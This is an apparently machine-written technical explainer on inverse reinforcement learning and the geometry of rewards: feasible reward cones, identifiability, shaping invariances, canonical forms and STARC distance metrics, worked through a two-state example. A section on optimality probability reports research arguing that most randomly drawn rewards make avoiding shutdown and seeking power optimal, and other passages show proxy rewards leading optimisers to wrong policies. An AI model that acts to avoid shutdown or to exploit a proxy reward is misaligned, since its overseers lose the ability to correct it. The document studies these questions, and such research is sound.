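$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality for each state. These inequalities are linear in $r$, so each one allows half of reward space, and together they cut out a cone.

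When the reward also depends on the action, the same argument applies to $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$, compared across actions. For the policy that goes to B and stays, $v(\text{A}) = r_2 + r_3$ and $v(\text{B}) = 2r_3$. The condition in A is $r_2 + r_3 \ge r_1 + \tfrac12(r_2 + r_3)$, which is $x \ge 0$. The condition in B is $2r_3 \ge r_4 + \tfrac12(r_2 + r_3)$, which rearranges to $x \ge y$. These inequalities give the two sides of the cone found above. The local test works because neighbouring corners differ in one state's action, and a corner that is at least as good as all its neighbours is a maximum over the whole polytope.

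The two descriptions differ when a policy leaves some state unvisited. The reward $(1,0,0,2)$ makes always staying in A optimal, since $x = -2$ and $y = -\tfrac23$. The policy "stay in both states" fails the local conditions because leaving B would give a higher return than staying there, even though an agent that starts in A and stays never reaches B. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore requires the expert's action to be optimal only in states that the expert visits.

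Restricting rewards to depend only on states can shrink a cone until it is useless. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases: only the zero reward makes the policy optimal, some non-zero rewards do but always with ties, or some reward makes it strictly optimal. Cycling falls into the second case. With rewards $r_\text{A}$ and $r_\text{B}$ for the states, $x = r_\text{B} - r_\text{A}$ and $y = \tfrac23(r_\text{B} - r_\text{A})$, so cycling is optimal only if the two rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio also point out that a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can move such a problem into either of the other cases, and that no finite amount of data rules this out. When a strict solution exists, the number of samples their method needs grows with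 the inverse square of the margin by which the expert's actions can be better than the alternatives.

### What demonstrations leave undecided

If an expert settles in B, we learn only that the reward lies in a cone. Every bonus from $-1$ to 3 is consistent with this behaviour, and watching the expert for longer would not narrow the range. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, credits Russell (1998) with the observation that perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

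Zhu and colleagues took the full optimal policy of a $16 \times 16$ grid world, which has 256 states, and searched the cone for a reward that was sparse but clearly separated the expert's actions from the alternatives. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its best policy matched the expert's action in 94% of states. The constraints require the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so the remaining mismatches are presumably ties or numerical error.

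Where a reward lies within the cone determines whether it admits such ties. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) call the rewards that explain an expert the feasible reward set. They fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the feasible set is a slice of the normal cone. They prove that for any reward in the relative interior of this set, the optimal set is exactly the smallest face containing the expert. (A point is in the relative interior if small moves from it, in any direction along which the set extends, stay in the set.) For a deterministic expert, the smallest face is a single corner.

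Suppose $R$ is in the relative interior of the cone, and some policy outside the face ties with the expert under $R$. Another reward $R'$ in the cone ranks that policy strictly below the expert. Moving a little from $R$ directly away from $R'$ would then rank the policy above the expert, so the new reward would be outside the cone. But a small enough move in this direction from the relative interior stays in the cone, so there is no such tie.

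On the cone's boundary, at least one other corner ties with the expert, as cycling does at $b = 3$. A reward can reach the limits set by fixing the scale without creating a tie. The true reward $(0,0,1,0)$ is at these limits because three of its entries are zero, yet it makes settling in B uniquely optimal. The constant reward $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ has no zero entries, but it makes every policy optimal. A solver that returns any feasible reward may return this one.

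If an optimal expert randomises, the cone is narrower. For example, leaving A with probability $\tfrac13$ at each step and then staying in B gives the midpoint of the edge from $\eta_1$ to $\eta_2$. Only rewards with $x = 0$ and $y \le 0$ make this point optimal. The uniformly random policy gives a point inside the triangle, so only rewards with $x = y = 0$ make it optimal. Someone who acts uniformly at random is therefore either indifferent or not optimising, and the second is often more plausible.

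Kim and colleagues mainly study suboptimal experts. For each demonstrator, they assume a known bound on how far its return falls short of the optimal return. Each bound again gives linear inequalities on the reward, with some slack, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy the inequalities for every demonstrator. A new demonstrator removes some rewards exactly when its bound is smaller than the largest shortfall that any remaining reward assigns to it.

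They tested this in a $20 \times 20$ grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best return under the recovered reward. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.043. For maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a single reward to the pooled behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five tools. The learned model ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one in 75% of comparisons, while the maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%. However, a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown.

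### Cutting the cone with comparisons

People can also say which of two runs they prefer. If $\Phi(\xi)$ is the vector of discounted feature totals along a run $\xi$, preferring $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$ implies

$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\right) \ge 0,$$

so each answer cuts the space of feature weights $w$ with a plane through the origin and keeps one side.

With the features "leaves A" and "stays in B", $R_b$ has weights $(b, 1)$. The run that settles in B has feature totals $(1,1)$ and the one that cycles has $(\tfrac43, 0)$, so preferring the first gives $b \le 3$, which the demonstration had already shown. Comparing two suboptimal runs gives a tighter bound. In one, the agent waits a step before going to B and staying there, with totals $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. In the other, it goes to B, returns to A, and then settles in B, with totals $(\tfrac54, \tfrac14)$. The true reward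 favours waiting, and this answer gives $-\tfrac34 b + \tfrac14 \ge 0$, or $b \le \tfrac13$. Demonstrations cannot supply this constraint because an expert would never demonstrate either run.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds of feedback in this way: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to a run, and emergency stops, which they interpret as a preference for halting over continuing. If people always choose the better option, all four reduce to inequalities like the one above. Five demonstrations left a smaller region of weights than five pieces of any other kind of feedback, and five emergency stops left the largest. A demonstration rules out every alternative action at each state it passes through, whereas a comparison supplies one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left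 the smallest region, because they can also rank bad runs against each other.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and they propose choosing several environments whose constraints complement each other. In the two-state example, changing only the discount factor narrows the range of possible rewards. If an expert settles in B at $\gamma = 0.5$, then $-1 \le b \le 3$. Observing the same behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$ lowers the upper limit to about 2.1, and observing it at $\gamma = 0.1$ raises the lower limit to $-\tfrac19$. In Larian and colleagues' experiments, choosing environments and feedback this way gave lower regret in unseen environments than spreading the same budget uniformly.

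The remaining choice is which comparison to ask about next. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, find a centre of the current region and construct two hypothetical outcomes whose comparison divides the region through that centre. Either answer rules out a substantial part of the region. For $n$ features, the method needs on the order of $n \log \kappa$ answers, where $\kappa$ grows with the desired precision. With the two features above, only the angle of $w$ matters, so if the angle starts within a quarter-turn and each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers would fix it to within a tenth of a degree.

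The method is efficient, but it treats every answer as exact, so one mistaken answer permanently removes the true weights. Shi and Knox stress that the constraints never conflict, but this is because no question retests an earlier answer. The lack of conflict is therefore not evidence that the answers were right.

### Choosing a central reward

If no more feedback is available, one still has to pick a reward from the cone. Lazzati and Metelli propose the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of it. Optimising this reward in a new environment gives a policy with the smallest average regret over the rewards that explain the expert. Regret is the best possible return minus the policy's return. The best possible return doesn't depend on which policy one picks, and the policy's return is linear in the reward, so minimising the average regret is the same as maximising the return under the average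 reward.

For a deterministic expert, their rescaled centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the others in each state the expert visits, and $1/|A|$ to every action in unvisited states. An expert who settles in B yields $(0,1,1,0)$, which is the proxy $R_b$ with $b = 1$. This reward is well inside the cone, so there are no ties at $\gamma = 0.5$. It also keeps settling in B optimal at every other discount factor, because the threshold $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ never falls below 2. A less central choice, such as $b = 2.5$, would fail at $\gamma = 0.9$.

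The centroid still rewards leaving A for its own sake, though the expert left A only to reach B. If a new environment made it impossible to stay in B, the agent would cycle to collect this reward, while its true return stayed at zero. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the new environment reversed the grid's directional controls, and the agents tended to replay the expert's actions wherever they could. Averaging protects against an extreme choice of reward, but it adds no information about what the expert wanted.

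### Sets of policies that no reward can single out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether, given a set of acceptable policies, some Markov reward makes all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier history. They prove that no such reward exists for some sets, such as the four policies in a grid that satisfy the instruction "always move the same direction".

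The two-state environment has a small version of this if the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. The four deterministic policies then have four distinct occupancy measures:

| Policy | Occupancy measure |
|---|---|
| Stay in both states | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| Go in both states | $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ |
| Stay in A, go from B | $(\tfrac32, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$ |
| Go from A, stay in B | $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac32, 0)$ |

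They are the corners of a quadrilateral. Suppose people would accept either policy that takes the same action everywhere. These two policies are at opposite corners, so the line between them is a diagonal, and it crosses the other diagonal at

$$\tfrac34(1,0,1,0) + \tfrac14(0,1,0,1) = \left(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,\tfrac34,\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac32,0,0,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac32,0\right).$$

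If both accepted policies earn the maximum return $M$, the crossing point also earns $M$. The crossing point is also the average of the two rejected policies, and neither can earn more than $M$, so both earn exactly $M$. Any reward that makes the accepted policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. The optimal policies must form a face, so they cannot be just the two ends of a diagonal. Abel and colleagues show the same for the opposite pair, the policies that use each action in exactly one state, and report that no choice of transitions or discount factor changes this.

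When the agent always starts in A, a more mundane obstacle is that "stay in both states" and "stay in A, go from B" have the same occupancy measure, so no reward can favour one over the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes. That seems right if the starting state is certain, but not if it is only the one used in training.

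*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general test for whether a set of policies is the full optimal set for some reward. The set passes exactly when one can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains every policy that uses only permitted actions, and no others. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and $-1$ for the rest makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, for any reward, each action has the same value under every optimal policy, so the permitted actions are the best ones in each state. In terms of the polytope, a face consists of the points where certain entries are zero. It follows that no reward makes a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, uniquely optimal.

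The test assumes that an optimal policy is optimal from every state. If the agent always starts in A and the only non-zero reward is $-1$ for staying in B, "stay in both states" and "cycle forever" both earn the maximum of 0. The uniformly random policy takes only actions that one of these policies takes, but it sometimes stays in B, so it earns $-\tfrac14$.

Abel and colleagues use a linear program to find a suitable reward for a given set of acceptable policies or show that none exists. They require equal returns for all acceptable policies and a margin $\epsilon$ over every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is zero, no reward works. They tested 200 random sets of policies per setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and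 the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The program extends to several environments by combining their constraints, but a set may have a suitable reward in each environment without having a single reward that works in all of them.

It sometimes helps to require only that every acceptable policy have a higher return than every unacceptable one. Suppose people accept every policy in the table except "go in both states". No reward makes exactly those three optimal, but a reward of $-1$ for each "go" gives them returns of $0$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and gives the rejected policy $-2$. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that one reward and a threshold can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the convex hulls of their occupancy measures don't meet. (The convex hull of some points is the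 set of all their weighted averages.) The crossing diagonals do meet, so no reward and threshold can separate those policies.

Miura proves that several rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate any set of deterministic policies from the others, provided no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one. For the "same action everywhere" set, one reward can give $+1$ for leaving A and $-1$ for leaving B, and the other can reverse the signs. Both accepted policies earn 0 under each reward, while each rejected policy earns $-\tfrac12$ under one of them, so requiring at least $-\tfrac14$ under both picks out the right pair. This works only if the agent treats the thresholds as constraints. If it maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards instead, the problem of the crossing diagonals remains, because that sum is a single reward.

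### How often a random reward favours a policy

The probability that a randomly drawn reward makes a policy optimal is the probability that the reward lies in the policy's normal cone. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this the optimality probability in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. When all directions are equally likely, it depends only on the cone's angle, and sharper corners have wider cones. Always staying is the sharpest corner of the original triangle, at about 29 degrees, so its cone spans about 180 − 29 = 151 degrees, or 41.9% of the full circle of directions.

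The answer changes a great deal with the distribution, as these shares for the agent that starts in A show.

| How the reward is drawn | Always stay | Go to B and stay | Cycle for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal rewards for the four pairs | 41.9% | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| A reward of 1 on one random pair, 0 elsewhere | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Independent rewards for the two states, from the same continuous distribution | 50% | 50% | 0% |
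| Equal probability for each deterministic policy | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Lazzati and Metelli constructed a distribution of the last kind after proving that a uniform distribution over rewards between $-1$ and 1 can favour some policies over others. Their construction counts "always stay" twice, once for each action the agent might take in B. None of these distributions is neutral in every respect, so a statement about what "most rewards" favour is incomplete unless it defines "most".

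Turner and colleagues compare how many rewards favour each action by relabelling states. Suppose going left gives the agent certain options, and going right gives it a copy of those options in different states, plus some others. If a reward makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Different rewards remain different after the swap, so among all relabelled versions of a reward, at least as many favour right as favour left. The argument relies only on this symmetry and doesn't assume a particular distribution over rewards.

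Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which typically leaves an agent in a single state permanently. If avoiding shutdown lets the agent settle in either of two other states, and the rewards of all three states are drawn independently from the same distribution, avoiding shutdown is optimal about two thirds of the time when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They define power as the average optimal return over random rewards, after removing the reward of the current state and rescaling. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a terminal state has power $\tfrac12$, the mean of one draw. A state from which the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has power $\tfrac23$, the mean of the larger of two draws. Their theorems show that in environments with certain symmetries, most rewards make it optimal to seek power in this sense.

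The theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the policies that training produces to future work. The theorems also don't describe how designers choose rewards. A distribution concentrated on a reward for being shut down makes shutdown optimal with certainty, and even gives the terminal state the most power.

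## Removing differences between rewards that no policy can detect

A reward function for a small environment can be written as a short vector, but the angle between two such vectors can be large even when every policy has the same return under both. In a two-state example, A has a credit of 0 and B a credit of 10, and we add to every reward the discounted credit of the next state minus the credit of the current one. This changes the true reward $R_0 = (0,0,1,0)$ to $(0,5,-4,-10)$. Staying in B, which is what people wanted, now has a reward of −4, and the angle between the two vectors is about 110 degrees. Yet every policy keeps its old return, including always staying (0), settling in B (1) and cycling (0).

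The raw angle can also be small between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Applying the same credits to $-R_0$ gives $(0,5,-6,-10)$. This is only 8.5 degrees from $(0,5,-4,-10)$, but settling in B now returns $-1$ and is the worst policy. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about straight-line distance. Multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing its ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

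### Three changes that preserve the ordering

The credits above are an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a run, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over the starting states. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is also potential shaping, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

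When the reward depends on the next state, next-state redistribution changes $R(s,a,s')$ across next states while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as S'-redistribution. Suppose the floor in A is slippery, so that "go" reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Adding 10 for reaching B and $-40$ for slipping changes the expected reward by $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 40 = 0$. Individual runs now have very different totals, but no policy's return changes. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value.

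Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant $c > 0$, which multiplies every return by $c$.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The result assumes that the agent can reach every state. If it can't, the rewards in the unreachable states can also change without affecting the policy ordering.

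Few changes to the reward preserve the ranking of policies, because the ranking covers all policies, including randomised ones. The proxies $R_1$ and $R_2$, which give bonuses of 1 and 2 respectively for leaving A, both rank settling in B above cycling and cycling above always staying in A. Their rankings differ once we include a policy that settles in B with probability $\tfrac34$ and otherwise stays in A for the whole run. Its expected return is 1.5 under $R_1$, more than the 1.33 from cycling, but 2.25 under $R_2$, less than the 2.67 from cycling. Comparisons with such mixtures determine the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, so a ranking of all policies fixes the returns up to a shift and a positive scale.

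### Why the geometry allows no others

Averaging each reward over its possible next states removes redistribution. Shaping then adds a vector with the entry $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each state-action pair. Multiplying each state's flow constraint by $\Phi(s)$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\left[\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] = -\sum_s p_0(s)\,\Phi(s).$$

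The right side does not depend on the policy, so the shaping vector has the same dot product with every achievable occupancy measure. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any two of them. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) also describes the shaping vectors as a subspace perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures.

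Counting dimensions shows that no other vectors have this property. Shaping has one free number per state, so the shaping vectors span $|S|$ dimensions. The differences between occupancy measures span $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions when every state is reachable. These add up to $|S||A|$, the dimension of the whole space. In the example, each set spans two dimensions, and the shaping vectors are all the linear combinations of $(-\tfrac12,-1,0,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-1)$. The reward $(0,1,-1,-2)$, which mapped to the origin of the plane of cones in the previous section, is twice the second of these.

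Once shaping is removed, two rewards with the same policy ordering can differ only by a positive scale factor. If the remaining parts pointed in different directions, some change in the occupancy measure would raise one return and lower the other. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can be adjusted to produce a small enough version of this change, and the two rewards would then rank the original and adjusted policies differently. The remaining parts must therefore point in the same direction or both be zero.

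The starting distribution appears only on the right side of the equation above, so it affects how much shaping shifts the returns but not which vectors count as shaping. If two rewards give the same ordering of all policies for one starting distribution, they do so for every other starting distribution, provided each state remains reachable.

### Projecting onto the differences between policies

A canonical form is one reward that represents all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way to compute it is to average the reward over next states and then project it orthogonally onto the space of differences between occupancy measures. The projection can be computed by finding the potential that gives the shaped reward the smallest Euclidean norm. This is a least-squares problem with one unknown per state, and it doesn't require listing the polytope's corners.

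For $R_0$ the solution is $\Phi(\text{A}) = 0.4$ and $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.6$, and the canonical form is

$$(-0.2,\,-0.1,\,0.7,\,-0.4).$$

The three corners now return $-0.4$, $0.6$ and $-0.4$, so settling in B is still better than the other two by exactly 1. The misleading vector $(0,5,-4,-10)$ has the same projection as $R_0$. Projection reduces the misleading vector's length from 11.9 to 0.84 and the length of $R_0$ from 1 to 0.84.

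This step projects onto the space of differences between occupancy measures, which Skalse and Abate specify as the subspace parallel to the set of occupancy measures. Some texts describe it as projecting onto the linear span of the occupancy measures, which has one more dimension because it also contains the measures themselves. Projecting onto the span removes only rewards that give every policy a return of zero. In the example, a constant reward of 1 gives every policy a return of 2, so this projection doesn't remove it but changes it to $(1,\tfrac43,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. The result looks like a preference for leaving A, though all policies still return 2. Projecting onto the space of differences sends the constant reward to zero.

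### Subtracting the value of a fixed policy

The other procedure, value-adjusted levelling, comes from *STARC*. Pick any policy $\pi$ and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its return from state $s$ under the reward in question. Then replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) - V^\pi(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

This is potential shaping with $V^\pi$ as the potential, so it preserves the ordering. It also cancels any earlier shaping. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the policy's value from each state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so using the new value as the potential removes $\Phi$ from the reward.

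With the uniformly random policy, the values under $R_0$ satisfy

$$V(\text{A}) = \tfrac14 V(\text{A}) + \tfrac14 V(\text{B}), \qquad V(\text{B}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 V(\text{A}) + \tfrac14 V(\text{B}),$$

so $V(\text{A}) = 0.25$ and $V(\text{B}) = 0.75$. The entry for staying in B becomes $1 - 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.625$, and the full result is

$$(-0.125,\, 0.125,\, 0.625,\, -0.625).$$

For the shaped reward $(0,5,-4,-10)$, the value of B is $0.75 - 10 = -9.25$. The entry for staying in B is then $-4 + 9.25 - 4.625 = 0.625$, as before, and the other three entries match as well.

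Each entry is the advantage of an action, which is how much more the agent gains by taking that action once and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ from the start. For example, leaving A once is worth 0.125 more than acting at random there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterises shaping terms, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, as exactly the rewards for which every action has zero advantage under every policy.

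Different policies give different canonical forms, so both rewards in a comparison must be levelled with the same $\pi$. The levelled vector above has length 0.90, slightly longer than the projection. But levelling is easier than projection in a large environment, because estimating the value of one fixed policy is a standard task that only requires samples of transitions. An error in the estimated values leaves some shaping in the reward, which changes the vector and any distance calculated from it, but not the ranking of policies.

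The canonical form that Gleave and colleagues proposed earlier removes shaping without using the transition probabilities, by averaging rewards over states and actions drawn from a chosen distribution. Skalse and colleagues point out that it does not remove next-state redistribution, so two rewards with the same policy ordering can still have different canonical forms.

### The same ordering and the same optimal policies

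Two rewards can have the same best policy but otherwise differ. Levelling makes these differences easy to see when $\pi$ is the policy that goes to B and stays there. The entries for $\pi$'s actions are then always zero, and $R_0$ becomes $(-\tfrac12, 0, 0, -\tfrac32)$. The entries $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac32$ are the losses from staying in A once and from leaving B once.

A reward makes this policy strictly optimal from both states exactly when it has the form $(-p, 0, 0, -q)$ after levelling, with $p$ and $q$ positive. To rank all policies as $R_0$ does, it must also have $q = 3p$. The proxy $R_b$ has $p = (1+b)/2$ and $q = (3-b)/2$, so it has the right optimal policy for every bonus $b$ between $-1$ and $3$, but ranks all policies correctly only at $b = 0$.

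Skalse and Abate describe the weaker condition in general. To change a reward without changing its optimal actions, choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, then choose rewards that satisfy

$$R'(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\psi(s') \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The losses of all other actions can be as large or as small as one likes. Except in an environment with a single state and two actions, there are always rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings.

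Agreement on the optimal policies is enough if the optimiser is certain to find one of them and every policy remains available. But training often stops early or searches only the policies that a particular neural network can represent, and then the ranking of the other policies matters too. At $b = 2.9$, settling in B earns a proxy return of 3.90 and cycling earns 3.87, so an optimiser that comes within 1% of the maximum may stop at cycling, which has a true return of 0 instead of 1. Using a reward to compare existing policies, none of which is optimal, also requires the full ordering.

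The data used to learn a reward determines which kind of agreement to expect. Demonstrations from a perfect expert can at best identify the optimal policies, but noisy demonstrations can identify more. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{advantage})$, where the advantage assumes optimal behaviour afterwards and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert chooses well. With $\beta = 1$, an expert with the reward $R_0$ stays in A 38% of the time and leaves B 18% of the time. Under $R_2$ these percentages are reversed. How often the expert makes each mistake depends on how much return the mistake loses, so unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

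This depends on the expert making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, so the inferred ordering is still correct. They also prove that no other departure from the model is guaranteed to be harmless, and they cite evidence that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

### When the environment changes

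Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that no policy can detect in one environment may matter in another. Suppose the slippery floor is repaired, so that "go" always reaches B. The agent no longer incurs the penalty of 40 for slipping, and the redistributed reward becomes the proxy $R_{10}$, which adds a bonus of 10 for each departure from A. Under $R_{10}$, cycling earns 13.3 and settling in B earns 11. No one could have told the redistributed reward apart from $R_0$ using data from the slippery environment.

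Skalse and Abate construct a grid world in which an agent that tries to move right on slippery ground goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. A reward of $-1$ for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for any move to the right. On dry ground, where the agent always goes straight right, the first reward discourages moving right and the second encourages it.

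More generally, Skalse and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that redistribution can give any expected reward to each state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed. Even a tiny change is enough, because fixing the expected reward under two different distributions imposes two separate linear conditions on the rewards for the possible next states, and those rewards can satisfy both.

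The theorem does not limit the size of the rewards, though, and when probabilities change only slightly, hiding a sizable bonus requires very large rewards. If repairs raise the chance of reaching B from 0.8 to only 0.81, rewards of 10 and $-40$ produce a hidden bonus of just 0.5. A hidden bonus of 10 would need rewards of 200 and $-800$. If the rewards have a known bound, the hidden change in expected reward shrinks in proportion to the change in probabilities.

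Using rewards that depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but shaping then causes a similar problem. The formula $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ remains correct when the transition probabilities change because it depends on the state the agent reaches. The table $(0,5,-4,-10)$ does not, because its 5 for leaving A is correct only if the agent always arrives in B. If "go" from A comes to succeed only 40% of the time, correct shaping would give an average of 2 per attempt, so the table contains a hidden bonus of 3. Any bonus above 2.4 makes it optimal to keep returning to A in the new environment, and that policy's true return is zero.

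Changing the discount factor breaks both versions if the shaping used the old $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, under the table $(0,5,-4,-10)$, settling in B has a return of $5 - 4 \times 9 = -31$ and cycling has a return of about $-21$, so always staying in A is optimal, with a return of 0. Under the true reward, settling in B would earn 9. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever actions affect transitions, data that leave shaping undetermined at one discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policies at another.

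Comparing two rewards in a known new environment only requires computing both canonical forms with that environment's transition probabilities and discount factor. Learning a reward that works in unknown environments requires more information. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), noisy expert behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when no non-constant potential produces shaping that is the same for every action in a state. The two-state environment meets this condition, but the assumption excludes $R_0$, which distinguishes staying in B from leaving it.

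Another option is to watch experts with the same reward in different environments. Each environment leaves its own shaping vectors undetermined, but together the environments leave only the vectors common to all of them. In the two-state example, observing noisy experts both where "go" from A always succeeds and where it sometimes fails determines the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain that exact transfer to arbitrary new dynamics requires knowing the reward this precisely.

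They also show that this can fail badly with finite data. In their counterexample, the true reward is 1 in one of two states, and actions have no effect on transitions in the first environment. All policies there visit the states equally often, so the negated reward explains the expert just as well. In the second environment, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$. Perfect knowledge of both experts would rule out the negated reward for any $\beta > 0$, but when $\beta$ is small, both experts are still nearly optimal under it. An agent that optimises the negated reward in a third environment, where actions matter, performs poorly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are by the angles between their spaces of shaping vectors, and derive guarantees that improve as these angles grow.

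*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) turns this into a method for choosing the environments in which to ask for demonstrations. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly queries the expert in the environment that would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. At each step, it projects the evidence from an environment onto the directions that the environment can identify, so that sampling noise doesn't move the estimate in directions the data contain no information about. In the experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known. If the expert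 departs from the model, they include an extra error term. For environments outside the available set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the expert provides.

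## Measuring the distance between a proxy and a true reward

Once shaping and redistribution are removed, any remaining difference between two rewards affects the return of some policy. The lengths of the two reward vectors don't matter, because positive scaling preserves the policy ordering, so the natural measure of distance is the angle between them. Skalse and colleagues built a family of distances on this idea, called STARC metrics, short for "standardised reward comparison".

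### From two rewards to one number

The recipe has three steps: canonicalise, normalise, take a distance. Take the true reward $R_0 = (0,0,1,0)$ and the proxy $R_2 = (0,2,1,0)$, which adds a bonus of 2 for leaving A. Orthogonal projection, the first of the two canonical forms in the previous section, turns them into

$$(-0.2,\,-0.1,\,0.7,\,-0.4) \quad\text{and}\quad (-1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0).$$

The next step is to divide each vector by its length, which is 0.84 for the first and 1.22 for the second. (A reward that gives every policy the same return has a canonical form of zero, which stays at zero.) The straight-line distance between the two normalised vectors is 1.01, on a scale from 0 for rewards with the same policy ordering to 2 for exact opposites.

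The angle contains the same information. The dot product of the two canonical vectors is 0.5, so the cosine is $0.5/(0.84 \times 1.22) \approx 0.49$ and the projected angle is about 61 degrees. For any bonus $b$,

$$\cos\theta_b = \frac{0.7 - 0.1b}{\sqrt{0.7\,(0.7 - 0.2b + 0.3b^2)}},$$

which gives 73 degrees at $b=3$ and 80.5 degrees at $b=4$. As the bonus grows without limit, the angle approaches 103 degrees, the angle between $R_0$ and the bonus on its own.

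Each step allows other choices. A STARC metric can use any linear canonical form that removes exactly shaping and redistribution. It can normalise with any norm, including the gap between the best and worst returns, and it can measure the final distance with any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm. These choices change the numbers. For example, levelling both rewards with the uniformly random policy instead of projecting them gives an angle of about 55 degrees at $b=2$, because levelling is not an orthogonal projection.

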